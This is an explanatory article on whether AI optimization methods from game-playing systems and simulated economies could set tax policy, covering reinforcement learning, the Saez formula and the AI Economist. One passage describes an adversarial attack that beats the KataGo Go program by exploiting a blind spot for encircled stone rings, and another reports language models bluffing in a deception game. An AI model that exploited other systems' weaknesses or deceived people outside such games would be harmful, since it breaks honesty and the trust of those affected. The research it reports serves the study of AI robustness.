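# Can AI optimize a society? What game-playing systems and simulated economies show

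## What an agent needs in order to optimize something

Optimization means finding the choice that makes some number as large or as small as possible. A delivery firm looks for the shortest route, and a chess player looks for the move most likely to win. Computers have become extremely good at this in certain settings. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) recounts that experts had thought such play was at least ten years away. Researchers have since applied related methods to economics. They build small economies in which simulated people work and trade, and train a program to set the taxes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes one such program whose tax schedule did better, within its simulated economy,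 than a schedule from standard tax theory.

Whether these methods could help governments choose taxes well depends largely on what the methods need in order to work. These requirements are easiest to see in a board game.

### The parts of the problem

The *agent* is whatever makes the choices, such as a program playing chess. The *state* is everything about the world at one moment that affects what happens next. In chess, this includes where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, and a few facts about the past, such as whether a king has already moved. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, which in chess is a legal move. The *rules* determine which state follows. The *score* (researchers also say "reward" or "objective") is the number that the agent tries to make as large as possible. Plaat explains that board games usually score a win as +1, a loss as −1, and a draw as 0,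 with every position before the end also scored 0. A *strategy* gives an action for each state. The agent is looking for a strategy because a good move in one position is of little use in the next.

The mathematical version of this list is called a Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical overview, defines it by a set S of states, a set A of actions, a function P that gives the probability of each possible next state once the agent has acted, and a function R that returns a number for each such step. P uses probabilities because many worlds contain chance, such as dice or weather. The agent aims for the highest total of R over time, often with later amounts counting for somewhat less.

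The definition is demanding because the state must contain all the information needed to predict the next state and the next score, given the action. Often the agent can see only part of the state, and the rest is the *hidden state*. A poker player can't see the other players' cards, but knows the deck and can work out the odds.

The word "policy" often causes confusion in this field. Rawat points out that economists use it to mean a rule that a government, central bank or regulator sets, such as a tax schedule or a licensing requirement. Machine-learning researchers use it to mean the agent's own decision rule. Economists evaluate a policy by asking how people will respond to the new rule, while machine-learning researchers compute how high a score the decision rule earns, usually in a world that stays the same. From here on, *policy* means only a rule that a government or other authority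 sets, and *strategy* means what an agent has learned to do.

### Learning by trial and error

A *simulator* is a program that computes what happens after an action and can be restarted and run as often as its users like. The rules of chess fully define the game, so they give a perfect simulator. For a robot arm, engineers write a program that approximates the physics. For an economy, someone has to specify how simulated workers respond to wages and taxes, and that specification may be wrong. *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (Jiang, 2025) distinguishes two uses of simulators in reinforcement learning (RL) that researchers often confuse. One is as a close replica of the real system, accurate enough that a strategy trained in it can be used directly in the real system. The other is as a rough sandbox for testing whether the training method works, and the resulting strategy is disposable.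 An impressive tax schedule from a simulated economy could therefore be a policy fit for real use or just a by-product of testing a method, depending on which kind of simulator produced it.

*Reinforcement learning* is learning a strategy by trial and error from the scores that actions bring. The agent starts with a poor strategy, often a random one, acts, receives a score, and shifts towards the actions that led to higher scores. The awkward part is timing. In chess the score arrives only at the end, perhaps thirty moves after the blunder that decided the game. One standard remedy has the agent keep an estimate V(s) of how well it can expect to do from each state s, and correct that estimate after every step:

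V(s) ← V(s) + α [R′ + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the next state, R′ is the score received on the way there, γ is the discount on later scores, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose a chess program rates a position at 0.50, makes its move, and reaches a position that it rates at 0.70. Chess gives no score in the middle of a game and needs no discount, so R′ is 0 and γ is 1. If α is 0.1, the first estimate rises by a tenth of the gap, to 0.52. Over many games, wins and losses change the estimates for the final positions first, then for earlier positions, back to the openings. The formula does not contain P, so the agent can learn without being given the probabilities, as long as it has a steady supply of examples of what followed each state.

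An agent must also try actions that look worse than the best one it knows. Plaat compares this with moving to a new neighbourhood and finding a route to the supermarket. Someone who always takes that first route spends no time experimenting, but will probably never find the shortest one. A common method is to take the best action known so far 90% of the time and a random one the other 10%. Random actions do almost no harm in a simulator, but residents would bear the consequences if a town set its tax rate at random every tenth year.

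A game-playing agent also needs opponents. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines *self-play* by the agent's interactions with copies or past versions of itself. The opposition therefore gets stronger as the agent does. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that OpenAI Five, a program that learned the team video game Dota 2 without any records of human play, played 80 percent of its games against its latest version and 20 percent against older ones. The older versions were meant to prevent what the developers call strategy collapse, where an agent learns a few tricks that beat its immediate predecessor and forgets how to play against other opponents. A copy of the agent is a good opponent in a contest where both sides want only to win, but it is much less clear that a copy can represent a taxpayer well.

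Learning this way takes an enormous number of trials. Go has around 10^170 possible positions, so an agent must learn from a tiny sample of them and generalize. It needs more trials when results depend partly on chance, because one lucky result is weak evidence about an action, and when the score arrives late. Rawat writes that algorithms that start with no knowledge of their task need millions of rounds of trial and error to find what animals pick up quickly. Researchers who have a simulator can vary anything they like and generate millions of runs at negligible cost, a position Rawat calls "simulator omnipotence". Economists mostly have to work with data on what people happened to do. Experiments in the real system are possible, but slow. Jiang observes that collecting the data in clinical trials easily takes months, and that getting a reinforcement-learning method to work on an unfamiliar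 problem can take many attempts even in a fast simulator.

When training ends, the developers usually freeze the strategy and put it to use. AlphaGo, for example, did not keep learning during its match with Lee Sedol. A frozen strategy can draw only on what the simulator contained, so if the simulator was wrong about something, the agent cannot learn that later.

In a simulated economy, the workers may be learning agents, each with its own score, such as income minus the effort of earning it. The agent that sets policy for them is the *planner*. Its actions are tax rates or similar rules, and its score is some measure of how the whole economy is doing. Training the planner and workers together is harder than training either alone, because the workers' best strategy changes whenever the planner changes the tax, and the best tax changes as the workers learn.

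### A town sets one tax rate

In the simplest planner's problem, a town taxes all income at one flat rate, t, and wants to raise as much revenue as it can. A rate of 100 percent fails because people respond to taxes. They can change their hours, their effort, their careers, the form and timing of their pay, and how much of it they report (Saez, Slemrod and Giertz, 2009, *The Elasticity of Taxable Income with Respect to Marginal Tax Rates*). Economists summarize these responses in one number, the *elasticity*, e, which is the percentage by which income rises when the share that people keep after tax rises by one percent. If the tax falls from 50 percent to 49.5 percent, the share kept rises from 50 percent to 50.5 percent, an increase of one percent. With e = 0.25, income then rises by about a quarter of one percent.

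Suppose that e is the same at every tax rate, and measure income in units where the town would earn 1 if there were no tax. Income is then (1 − t)^e, the same form that MIT's *The Elasticity of Taxable Income* (2012), a set of lecture notes, uses. Revenue is the rate times the income:

R(t) = t(1 − t)^e

At the best rate, a tiny change in t neither raises nor lowers revenue, so the slope of R is zero:

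(1 − t)^e − e·t·(1 − t)^(e−1) = 0

Dividing both sides by (1 − t)^(e−1) leaves 1 − t − e·t = 0, and therefore

t* = 1/(1 + e)

With e = 0.25 the best rate is 1/1.25, or 80 percent.

| Tax rate | Income (1 = no tax) | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.880 | 0.352 |
| 60% | 0.795 | 0.477 |
| 80% | 0.669 | 0.535 |
| 90% | 0.562 | 0.506 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Saez and colleagues' derivation of the formula shows why revenue peaks where it does. A small rise in the rate t collects more tax on the income people already report, but it also shrinks that income. For each dollar gained from the higher rate, the town loses e × t/(1 − t) dollars from the drop in income. With e at 0.25 and a rate of 50 percent, t/(1 − t) equals 1, so the loss is 25 cents. At 80 percent it equals 4, so the loss is the whole dollar, and raising the rate further reduces revenue.

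In terms of the chess example, the actions are the possible tax rates, the rule is the income formula, and the score is revenue. There is hardly any state, because each year's income depends only on that year's rate. A learning agent that used this formula as its simulator could try all 101 whole-number rates in a fraction of a second and settle on 80%. A real town that changed its rate once a year would need about a century to try them all, and good and bad years would make the results harder to compare.

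A line of calculus can solve this problem without AI, and Rawat finds that exact methods generally match or beat learning wherever they are feasible. Learning becomes attractive when there are many tax brackets, thousands of different households, and decisions whose effects last for years, but the problem's logic and assumptions stay the same.

### What the town took for granted

Eighty percent is the right answer to the problem as the town wrote it down. The town assumed that its rules were fixed, that it knew e, and that everyone agreed on the goal.

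Having fixed rules here means that the income formula still holds after the tax rate reaches 80 percent. Residents do not move to the next town, vote out the council, or find a new way to describe their wages. Real taxpayers do sometimes relabel their income. The MIT notes describe American business owners who shift income between the corporate and personal tax systems, depending on which rate is lower, without changing what the business does. A simulator without a corporate tax cannot represent that response.

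Kleven, Kreiner and colleagues (2025), in *Micro versus Macro Labor Supply Elasticities*, used Danish administrative records to estimate e both soon after a tax change and much later. They put the elasticity of earnings at roughly 0.2 in the short run and around 0.5 in the long run, because much of the response has to wait until people change jobs. In the town's formula, an elasticity of 0.2 gives a best rate of 83 percent, and 0.5 gives 67 percent. A council that measured the early response and kept the rate at 83 percent would in the long run collect about 12 percent less than at 67 percent. The delay also means the problem has a state after all, because this year's income depends on the jobs people hold, and so on the taxes of earlier years.

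The value of e also differs between people. In *Substitution and Income Effects of Labor Income Taxation*, Graber, Håvarstein and colleagues (2026) estimate that it rises from about 0.1 for middle earners to around 0.45 for high earners, excluding the effect of people being richer or poorer. A town could use an average, but the average would change whenever the mix of residents did.

Finally, the agent needs a goal. At an 80 percent tax rate, the residents earn a third less than they would with no tax and keep a fifth of it, which leaves them with 13 percent of their untaxed income. A council that wanted to build a hospital quickly might accept this. Most residents presumably would not, and some would say it depends on who gets the hospital. The calculation cannot settle that dispute, because somebody has to choose what to count before it can start.

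A *well-specified task* has fixed rules, a state that is measurable or has known odds, and an agreed score. Chess qualifies, and so does poker, because its hidden cards come from a known deck. The town's problem is well specified on paper. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), written with Manyika, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis sets out a similar test for whether a problem suits today's AI. It should have a vast space of possibilities to search, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear objective. Predicting the shapes of proteins met the test, and he thinks a great many problems in the natural sciences will too. But people may change their behaviour when they learn of a new tax, whereas publishing a prediction about a protein doesn't change how it folds. Jiang also lists the psychological side of human behaviour as hard to simulate accurately.

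Real societies may lack one or more of the three features. A tax rate that is the best available in a simulator can then perform poorly in a real society, and researchers call this drop in performance the sim-to-real gap. A government considering such a rate needs to know when a simulator's results hold in the real world.

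## What game-playing systems were given, and what they achieved

Chess and Go are well-specified tasks, and computer programs now play both far better than any person. Over the past decade, researchers have moved on to games that are harder to work with. Some hide part of the state, some run in real time for thousands of decisions, and some can't be won without allies. Whenever a game lacked a convenient feature of chess and Go, developers had to find a substitute, and these substitutes show what the methods depend on.

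### Exact rules and an open board

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, had the easiest conditions. Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it the full rules of chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) but no records of human games (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). It uses the rules to work out the position after each move, recognize when a game has ended, and score it.

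AlphaZero has two parts, a neural network and a search. Given a position, the network returns a probability p for each legal move and a forecast v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search then explores 800 continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly or that it has rarely tried so far. It ends with its own move probabilities, π, based on how often it came back to each move. These are usually better than the network's first guess, because the search has looked ahead. When the game ends with result z, training adjusts the network to make this quantity smaller:

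(z − v)² − π · log p

The first part is large when the forecast was wrong. The second is large when the network gave a low probability to moves the search preferred. (The full formula also has a term that keeps the network's internal numbers small.) A better network improves the search, which gives the network better training examples. This loop needs exact rules, because the search spends nearly all its time in positions that never appear on the real board.

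AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours, on about 5,000 specialized chips. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, with a minute for each move, and won 28 and drew 72. In shogi it won 90 games against the champion program Elmo, drew 2 and lost 8. In Go it beat an earlier DeepMind program by 60 games to 40. The developers did not test it against people, because chess programs had been ahead of people since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

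### Learning the rules from play

MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, had to plan without being given the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how it learned its own model of each game. For any sequence of moves, the model predicts which move to play next, who is likely to win, and what points the moves will bring, without having to predict what the board will look like. Training compares these predictions with what happened in real games and with the results of the search.

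MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was about twenty times that of a human tester.

MuZero still needed the real game to learn from. It saw 20 billion frames of each Atari game, which is more than ten years of play at 60 frames a second, and collected them in 12 hours. A version with a hundredth of the experience reached only about seven times the human tester's level. In Go, MuZero played about as well as a program that knew the exact rules, even when MuZero searched for about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, extra search stopped helping at around 100 look-aheads per move, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that errors in the learned model were the cause. A planner that learned its own model of an economy would probably hit this limit much earlier, because nobody can collect years of economic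 data in hours.

### Hidden cards and hidden pieces

MuZero's developers did not address games with hidden information, such as poker. The best bet in poker depends on what the opponent probably holds, which depends on how the opponent plays. A player who bets heavily only with strong cards reveals those cards, so good players have to be somewhat unpredictable.

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show a coin. One wins a point from the other if the coins match, and loses a point if they differ. A player who shows heads 70% of the time is predictable enough to lose an average of 0.4 points a round to an opponent who notices. A player who shows heads at random half the time breaks even on average against any opponent. When both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Game theorists call such a combination of strategies a *Nash equilibrium*.

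Matching pennies is also *zero-sum*, meaning one player gains exactly what the other loses. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy at least breaks even over many rounds against any opponent, provided the players take turns in any seat that has an advantage. A program that finds one therefore doesn't need to know anything about its opponents, which is why self-play works so well in these games.

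Ordinary self-play can fail to reach the equilibrium. One copy learns to show more heads, the other learns to exploit that, the first switches to tails, and the cycle can repeat. Poker programs avoid this by tracking *regret*, which is how much more each alternative would have won than the choice they made. They play high-regret alternatives more often, and in two-player zero-sum games their average strategies approach an equilibrium.

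Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, prepared a rough strategy in this way, then computed a more detailed one during play for the situation it had reached. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that Libratus beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player Texas hold'em in 2017. Both players started every hand with the same number of chips, so earlier wins and losses did not carry over.

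In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 ways, compared with 1,326 possible starting hands for a player in Texas hold'em. Pieces reveal their ranks only when they fight. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a program trained entirely by self-play over roughly 5.5 billion games. To stop its strategies from cycling during training, the researchers changed the score to penalize a player for straying from a reference strategy. Once play had settled, the resulting strategy became the new reference, and the process repeated. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong players on the Gravon website and reached third place in its rankings. It could not agree to a draw with an opponent, which the normal rules allow.

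Three years later, a much cheaper program was clearly better than any person. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) trained Ataraxos on 163 million games for a few thousand dollars. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Niemeijer had three weeks, with time to prepare between games. He was offered a bonus for each win and knew that the program would not adapt to him.

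Ataraxos handles hidden pieces with a second network that guesses what they are from the moves so far. The developers could train this network because their simulator had the true identity of every piece in every practice game. For most hidden facts about a society, such as how much income people leave off their tax returns, no such record exists. Sokota and colleagues conclude that practical AI is within reach for many strategic problems where someone can build "fast, accurate simulators".

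### Long games in real time

A game of Dota 2, between two teams of five, lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five made around 20,000 decisions per game, compared with about 80 moves in a typical chess game. It could see only the parts of the map near its own team. Learning from wins and losses alone would have been very slow, so its developers added points for intermediate events, such as collecting resources, and set these points using their own knowledge of the game.

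OpenAI Five trained for 180 days, spread over ten months, and OpenAI put its total experience at about 45,000 years of play. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions 2–0. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists several restrictions on the match:

- Players could choose from only 17 of the game's 117 characters.
- The match excluded items that let a player control several units at once.
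- Hand-written scripts made some of the program's decisions, including the order in which it bought items.
- The program received all the visible information at once as data, while a person has to look around the map.

The game's publisher also kept changing the rules. The last change came eight days before the match, and the developers adapted the existing agent instead of starting again. This saved a lot of time but left the agent weaker than it could have been. The developers later trained a new agent from scratch on only the final version, which took two months, and it won over 98% of its games against the adapted one. After each rule change, the developers could train the agent on the new version before the match.

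DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, in which two players build up economies and armies. With around 10^26 possible actions at each step, random exploration almost never finds a sensible plan. An agent that has learned to fight with ground troops, for example, will do worse at first if it tries aircraft, and may never discover that aircraft can win. AlphaStar therefore began by imitating people. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) reports that it first trained on 971,000 recorded games by the top 22% of players.

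AlphaStar was better than 84% of players after learning only by imitating humans. It then trained for 44 days in a "league" of agents. Some agents tried to beat everyone, while others only looked for weaknesses in the other agents. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares the second group to friends who help a player improve by exposing flaws. AlphaStar was still penalized during this later training for drifting too far from human play.

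*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, reports smaller experiments that tested how much the human data mattered. Agents reached a rating of 1,540 with human data but only 149 without it, well below the 418 of the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent. The full system, playing anonymously on the official server, ranked above 99.8% of players. It had to view the map through a movable camera, as people do, and could take at most 22 actions every five seconds.

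Some real-time games now take much less human data and computing power to master. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for the strategy game Generals.io through self-play, with a score that counted only wins and losses. After seven days of training on four graphics chips, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Their simulator could produce 40 million frames a second on one chip. Generals.io is simpler than StarCraft II, so the result doesn't show that AlphaStar could have succeeded without its human data.

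### More than two sides

Six-player poker is still zero-sum, but an equilibrium strategy no longer gives a player the guaranteed protection it gives in a two-player game. If each player picks a strategy from a different equilibrium, the combination may not be an equilibrium. Two players who help each other can also hurt a third who has made no mistakes. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* introduced Pluribus, which did very well anyway. Carnegie Mellon University reports that it came out ahead over 10,000 hands against 13 professionals, five at a time. Poker's ban on teaming up probably helped, since each player is still trying to beat all the others.

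In many situations people have partly shared interests, which economists call mixed motives. Suppose two drivers meet on a road, and each scores 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 if they crash. Everyone keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone keeping right. A program that trains with copies of itself will settle on one side, mostly by luck, and get a perfect score in training. If it settles on the left and then drives in a country where people keep right, it will crash every time.

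In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power before the First World War, write their orders in secret, and reveal them all at once. Nobody can win alone at the start, so players form alliances, which they are free to break. Researchers first studied "no-press" Diplomacy, in which players can't send messages and have to signal their intentions through moves. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes agents that first learned from human games and then improved through self-play. They did better against human-like opponents when self-play stopped early, or when the part that suggested moves kept imitating human play. Further self-play moved them away from strategies that people would understand.

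Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, turned this observation into a method. Their agent tries to score well but pays a penalty for playing differently from people. If people choose a move with frequency h, and the agent expects a score of Q from it, the best compromise is to play the move with a probability proportional to

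h × e^(Q/λ)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With three possible moves and some made-up numbers, this gives:

| Move | How often people play it | Expected score | Agent's choice, strong penalty (λ = 0.1) | Agent's choice, weak penalty (λ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.50 | 47% | 0.2% |
| B | 39% | 0.55 | 51% | 21% |
| C | 1% | 0.60 | 2% | 79% |

With a weak penalty, the agent mostly plays a move that people almost never make. The 0.60 estimate may come from games against copies of itself that respond in ways no person would. A strong penalty keeps the agent near moves that people recognize but still shifts it towards the better ones. The agent also trains against a model of human play built in the same way. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of the agent had higher average scores than anyone else who played more than two games.

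Cicero, which Meta published in *Science* in 2022, played the full game and negotiated in English. It needed human data for the conversation as well as for the moves. A promise to support someone's army is useful only if the other player understands it, and copies of Cicero talking only to each other could easily develop signals that mean nothing to anyone else. Cicero therefore learned its language from messages in human games, and a planning system like Bakhtin and colleagues' chose the moves that its messages were about. Over 40 anonymous online games with short negotiating turns, it scored more than double the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

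Taxpayers are more like Diplomacy players than chess players because their interests partly overlap and partly conflict with the government's. Their behavior also depends heavily on habits and expectations, which a system can learn only from data about people.

### How weak players beat a superhuman Go program

Go is a two-player zero-sum game in which both players see the whole board, so self-play should work at its best there. KataGo, a free Go program, is far stronger than any professional. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack in which researchers trained another program purely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, even though it plays poor Go and amateurs beat it easily.

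Its most effective method is to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it is too late. The attack could succeed even when KataGo ran 10 million look-aheads before each move. A Go expert on the research team learned the method and used it without a computer's help to win convincingly against several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developers then trained it on positions from the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the updated versions. A retrained attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. The developers added more positions in February 2024, and another attacker then won 56% against the May 2024 version, at 65,536 look-aheads per move. The training made attacks harder, but attackers still won more than half of their games using positions that people find easy to handle.

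In theory, a program at equilibrium would not have this weakness, but self-play covers only a tiny fraction of possible positions, and KataGo's copies would presumably have gained little by building these rings against each other.

Ordinary matches are unlikely to reveal a flaw like this. AlphaStar's opponents did not know they were playing it, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these matches did not measure how it would cope with opponents who could study it. OpenAI Five was open to the public for four days and won 99.4% of 7,257 games, counting abandoned games as wins. Of the 3,193 teams that played it, 29 beat it. A tax schedule stays in place much longer, and people can make a lot of money by finding its weak points.

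### General models at the games table

All of these programs trained for the particular games they played. Developers now also test general-purpose language models by having them play games against each other in arenas such as the one *Game Arena* (2026) presents. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) ranks language models on ten games, including board games, games with hidden information, and social games that depend on conversation.

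The ranking gives each model a strength s, and estimates the chance that model i beats model j as s_i/(s_i + s_j). A model of strength 3 should beat a model of strength 1 in three matches out of four. The system schedules more matches between models whose order is still unclear, which cut the total number of matches by about 62%. It also weights the ten games so that those with the most matches don't dominate the ranking. People chose this weighting, and a different one might put another model on top. The strengths are relative to the other models, and don't measure how well a model would do against people.

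Language models have become good at deception games. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had models play many matches of Blood on the Clocktower, in which a secret evil team tries to avoid exposure while killing the other players. The models coordinated elaborate bluffs with their teammates and reasoned together to uncover other models' plots, but they were still limited in planning over a long game. All the players were AI models, so the matches don't show whether the same bluffs would work on people.

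### The same conditions in mathematics

Mathematical proof can offer the same conditions as chess. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its rules are exact, because every step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed set of logical moves. The checker either accepts a proof or rejects it, so scoring is automatic. A failed attempt uses only computing time, so an AI system can try again as often as its developers can afford.

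In 2024 DeepMind applied AlphaZero's methods to mathematical proof. Its AlphaProof system treated each step of a proof in Lean as a move in a game, and solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Some solutions took up to three days, far longer than students get, as the system kept practising on variations of the problem. AI progress in mathematics has been extremely fast in 2026. Automatic checking lets researchers trust a long proof before anyone has read it.

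People still have to choose what to prove, and in the 2024 contest they translated the problems into Lean by hand. If a translation is wrong, the checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement, much as the town's formula gave a correct answer to a question most residents would not have asked.

### Which conditions each system had

Every system below had a score set by the rules of its game and a simulator that its developers could restart at will. Cicero's simulator covered the moves on the board but could only imitate how people negotiate.

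| System and game | Rules | View of the state | Opponents | Human games used in training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (chess, shogi, Go) | Supplied for planning | Full | One | None | Beat leading programs |
| MuZero (the same, plus Atari) | Learned from play | Full in board games | One, or none in Atari | None | Matched AlphaZero |
| Libratus (poker) | Supplied for planning | Opponent's cards hidden | One | None | Beat four top professionals |
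| Pluribus (poker) | Supplied for planning | Opponents' cards hidden | Five | None | Beat professionals, five at a time |
| DeepNash (Stratego) | In the simulator only | Opponent's pieces hidden | One | None | Third on Gravon |
| Ataraxos (Stratego) | Supplied for planning | Opponent's pieces hidden | One | None | 15 wins, 4 draws, 1 loss against a four-time world champion |
| OpenAI Five (Dota 2) | In the simulator only | Partial | One team of five | None | Beat the world champions, with 17 of 117 characters |
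| AlphaStar (StarCraft II) | In the simulator only | Partial | One | 971,000 | Above 99.8% of ranked players |
| Cicero (Diplomacy) | Supplied for planning | Board visible, private talks and intentions hidden | Six, with shifting alliances | Moves and messages | Top 10% of those who played more than one game |

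## The AI Economist: a tax schedule learned in a simulated economy

The learned tax schedule that did better than a textbook one came from a system called the AI Economist, which researchers at the software company Salesforce built with David Parkes, a computer scientist at Harvard. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of it. The system has seven tax rates, compared with one for the town in the earlier example, and it has no formula for how income responds to them. Instead, its simulated workers learn how to earn a living, and its planner learns how to tax them from the way they respond.

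### The workers and their world

The simulated economy, Gather-Trade-Build, is a square grid, 25 cells wide with four workers and 40 with ten. Some cells produce wood or stone, which grow back at random after a worker collects them. A worker can use one unit of each to build a house, which earns coins. Workers can also sell wood and stone to each other for up to 10 coins a unit, in a market that matches buyers' bids with sellers' offers. Every kind of action takes some effort, or labour.

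Workers differ mainly in building skill, which is the number of coins they earn per house, from 10 to 30. Without being assigned jobs, the least skilled learned to gather and sell materials, and the most skilled learned to buy materials and build.

A run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year the planner sets a *marginal rate* for each of seven income brackets. This rate applies only to the income inside its bracket, so a 50% rate on income between 39 and 84 coins takes 5 coins from someone who earns 49. Each rate can be any multiple of 5% from 0 to 100%, which allows about 1.8 billion different schedules. At the end of the year the planner collects the tax and divides it equally among the workers.

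The planner can see the workers' coins and materials, their incomes in the previous year, and market prices, but not their skills. Real governments have the same difficulty, because they can observe what people earn but not what people could earn if they tried harder.

### Two ways to score an economy

Each worker tries to maximize its own utility:

u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L

C is the worker's coins after tax and L is the labour it has done so far. The number η sets how quickly the value of extra coins falls as a worker gets richer. If η were 0.5, going from 100 coins to 200 would add 8.3 to utility, and going from 400 to 500 would add only 4.7.

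The planner's score needs a *social welfare function*, a formula that turns everyone's outcomes into one number for the whole society. The researchers used two, and trained separate planners for each. One was income-weighted utility:

W = Σ ω_i u_i, with each weight ω_i proportional to 1/income

A worker who earns a quarter as much as another therefore counts four times as much. The other was equality times productivity:

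W = [1 − N/(N − 1) × Gini] × Σ C_i

Here N is the number of workers, and productivity is the sum of their coins. The Gini index is a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount. The part in square brackets is equality, which is 1 when everyone has the same amount and 0 when one worker has everything.

Suppose four workers have 10, 10, 20 and 60 coins. The Gini index is 0.4, equality is 0.47, and the score is 47. If a tax left them with 18, 18, 22 and 32 coins, the total would fall from 100 to 90, but equality would rise to 0.83 and the score to 75. Unlike income-weighted utility, this formula doesn't count labour, so the planner's score doesn't fall if the workers exhaust themselves.

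### Training the workers and the planner together

All the workers share one neural network. It takes each worker's skill and surroundings as inputs, so it can produce a builder's strategy for one worker and a gatherer's for another. The planner has its own network.

The planner keeps changing the tax rates, so the workers' rewards keep shifting, and this can ruin the training. An untrained worker wanders around, spends effort and earns very little. If an untrained planner then takes most of that income, the worker may learn that doing nothing is best. The planner can't learn which taxes work if nobody earns any income.

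Zheng and colleagues avoided this by introducing the difficulties gradually. The workers first trained for 50 million steps without taxes, while the penalty for labour rose slowly. The researchers then added taxes, with a cap on rates. The cap started at 10%, according to the earlier preprint *The AI Economist* (2021), and rose over the next 27 million steps.

The researchers also made the planner behave randomly at first by adding a bonus for unpredictable choices to its score. Workers therefore learned to respond to many different schedules before the planner began to look for a good one. The bonus shrank over time, and the planner started improving its taxes after roughly 30 million steps. When the researchers reduced the bonus too quickly, the planner never improved, partly because it was learning from workers who still made poor choices. Even with these precautions, the planner's score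 fluctuated for much of the early training.

Training with taxes lasted a billion steps, or about ten million simulated tax years.

### The Saez formula

The researchers compared the planner with an economy without taxes, a simplified version of the 2018 US federal income tax, and a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. The Saez formula gives the best marginal rate τ at each income level z:

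τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + a(z) × e(z))

The formula comes from weighing the effects of a slightly higher marginal rate at income z. Everyone who earns more than z pays a little more tax, and the government hands the money back to the whole population. The people who pay it are worse off, and G(z) measures how much their losses matter. It is 1 if a coin taken from them matters as much as a coin taken from the average person, and 0 if their losses don't matter at all. As in the town, the higher rate also shrinks the income it applies to, here the income of people who earn about z. The tax lost this way depends on their elasticity e(z) and on a(z), which compares the income earned around z with the number of people above it.

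At the best rate, the gain from a further small rise equals the loss:

1 − G = a × e × τ/(1 − τ)

Solving this for τ gives the formula. The town's answer of 1/(1 + e) is the special case where G is 0, because the council cared only about revenue, and a is 1, because a flat tax applies to all income.

For a top bracket, a is the average income in the bracket divided by the gap between that average and the bracket's starting point. If the bracket starts at $100,000 and the people in it earn $200,000 on average, a is 2. With G at 0.2 and an elasticity of 0.25, the best top rate is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%.

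Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) give the full derivation in *LLM Economist* and identify a key assumption, that changing the rate in one bracket affects only the people whose income falls in that bracket.

Zheng and colleagues first tested their planner in a one-step economy where this assumption holds. Each of 100 workers chose once how much to work, and nobody's choice affected anyone else's income. The planner learned almost the same tax schedule as the Saez formula and reached the same welfare, which was substantially higher than under US tax rates or no taxes. Theory already gives the right answer for this economy, so the result showed that the training method works.

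### Results in the larger economy

In Gather-Trade-Build the planner did better than the Saez formula on both scores. These are its gains on the standard map:

| Workers | Gain in income-weighted utility | Gain in equality times productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 12% |
| 10 | 2% | 8.6% |

*The AI Economist* (2020) reports that the planner in the system's first version raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%, compared with no taxes.

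All of these figures come from the final stage of training, when the workers had already spent a very long time adapting to this planner. Later tests showed that the planner could fail against taxpayers it had not trained with.

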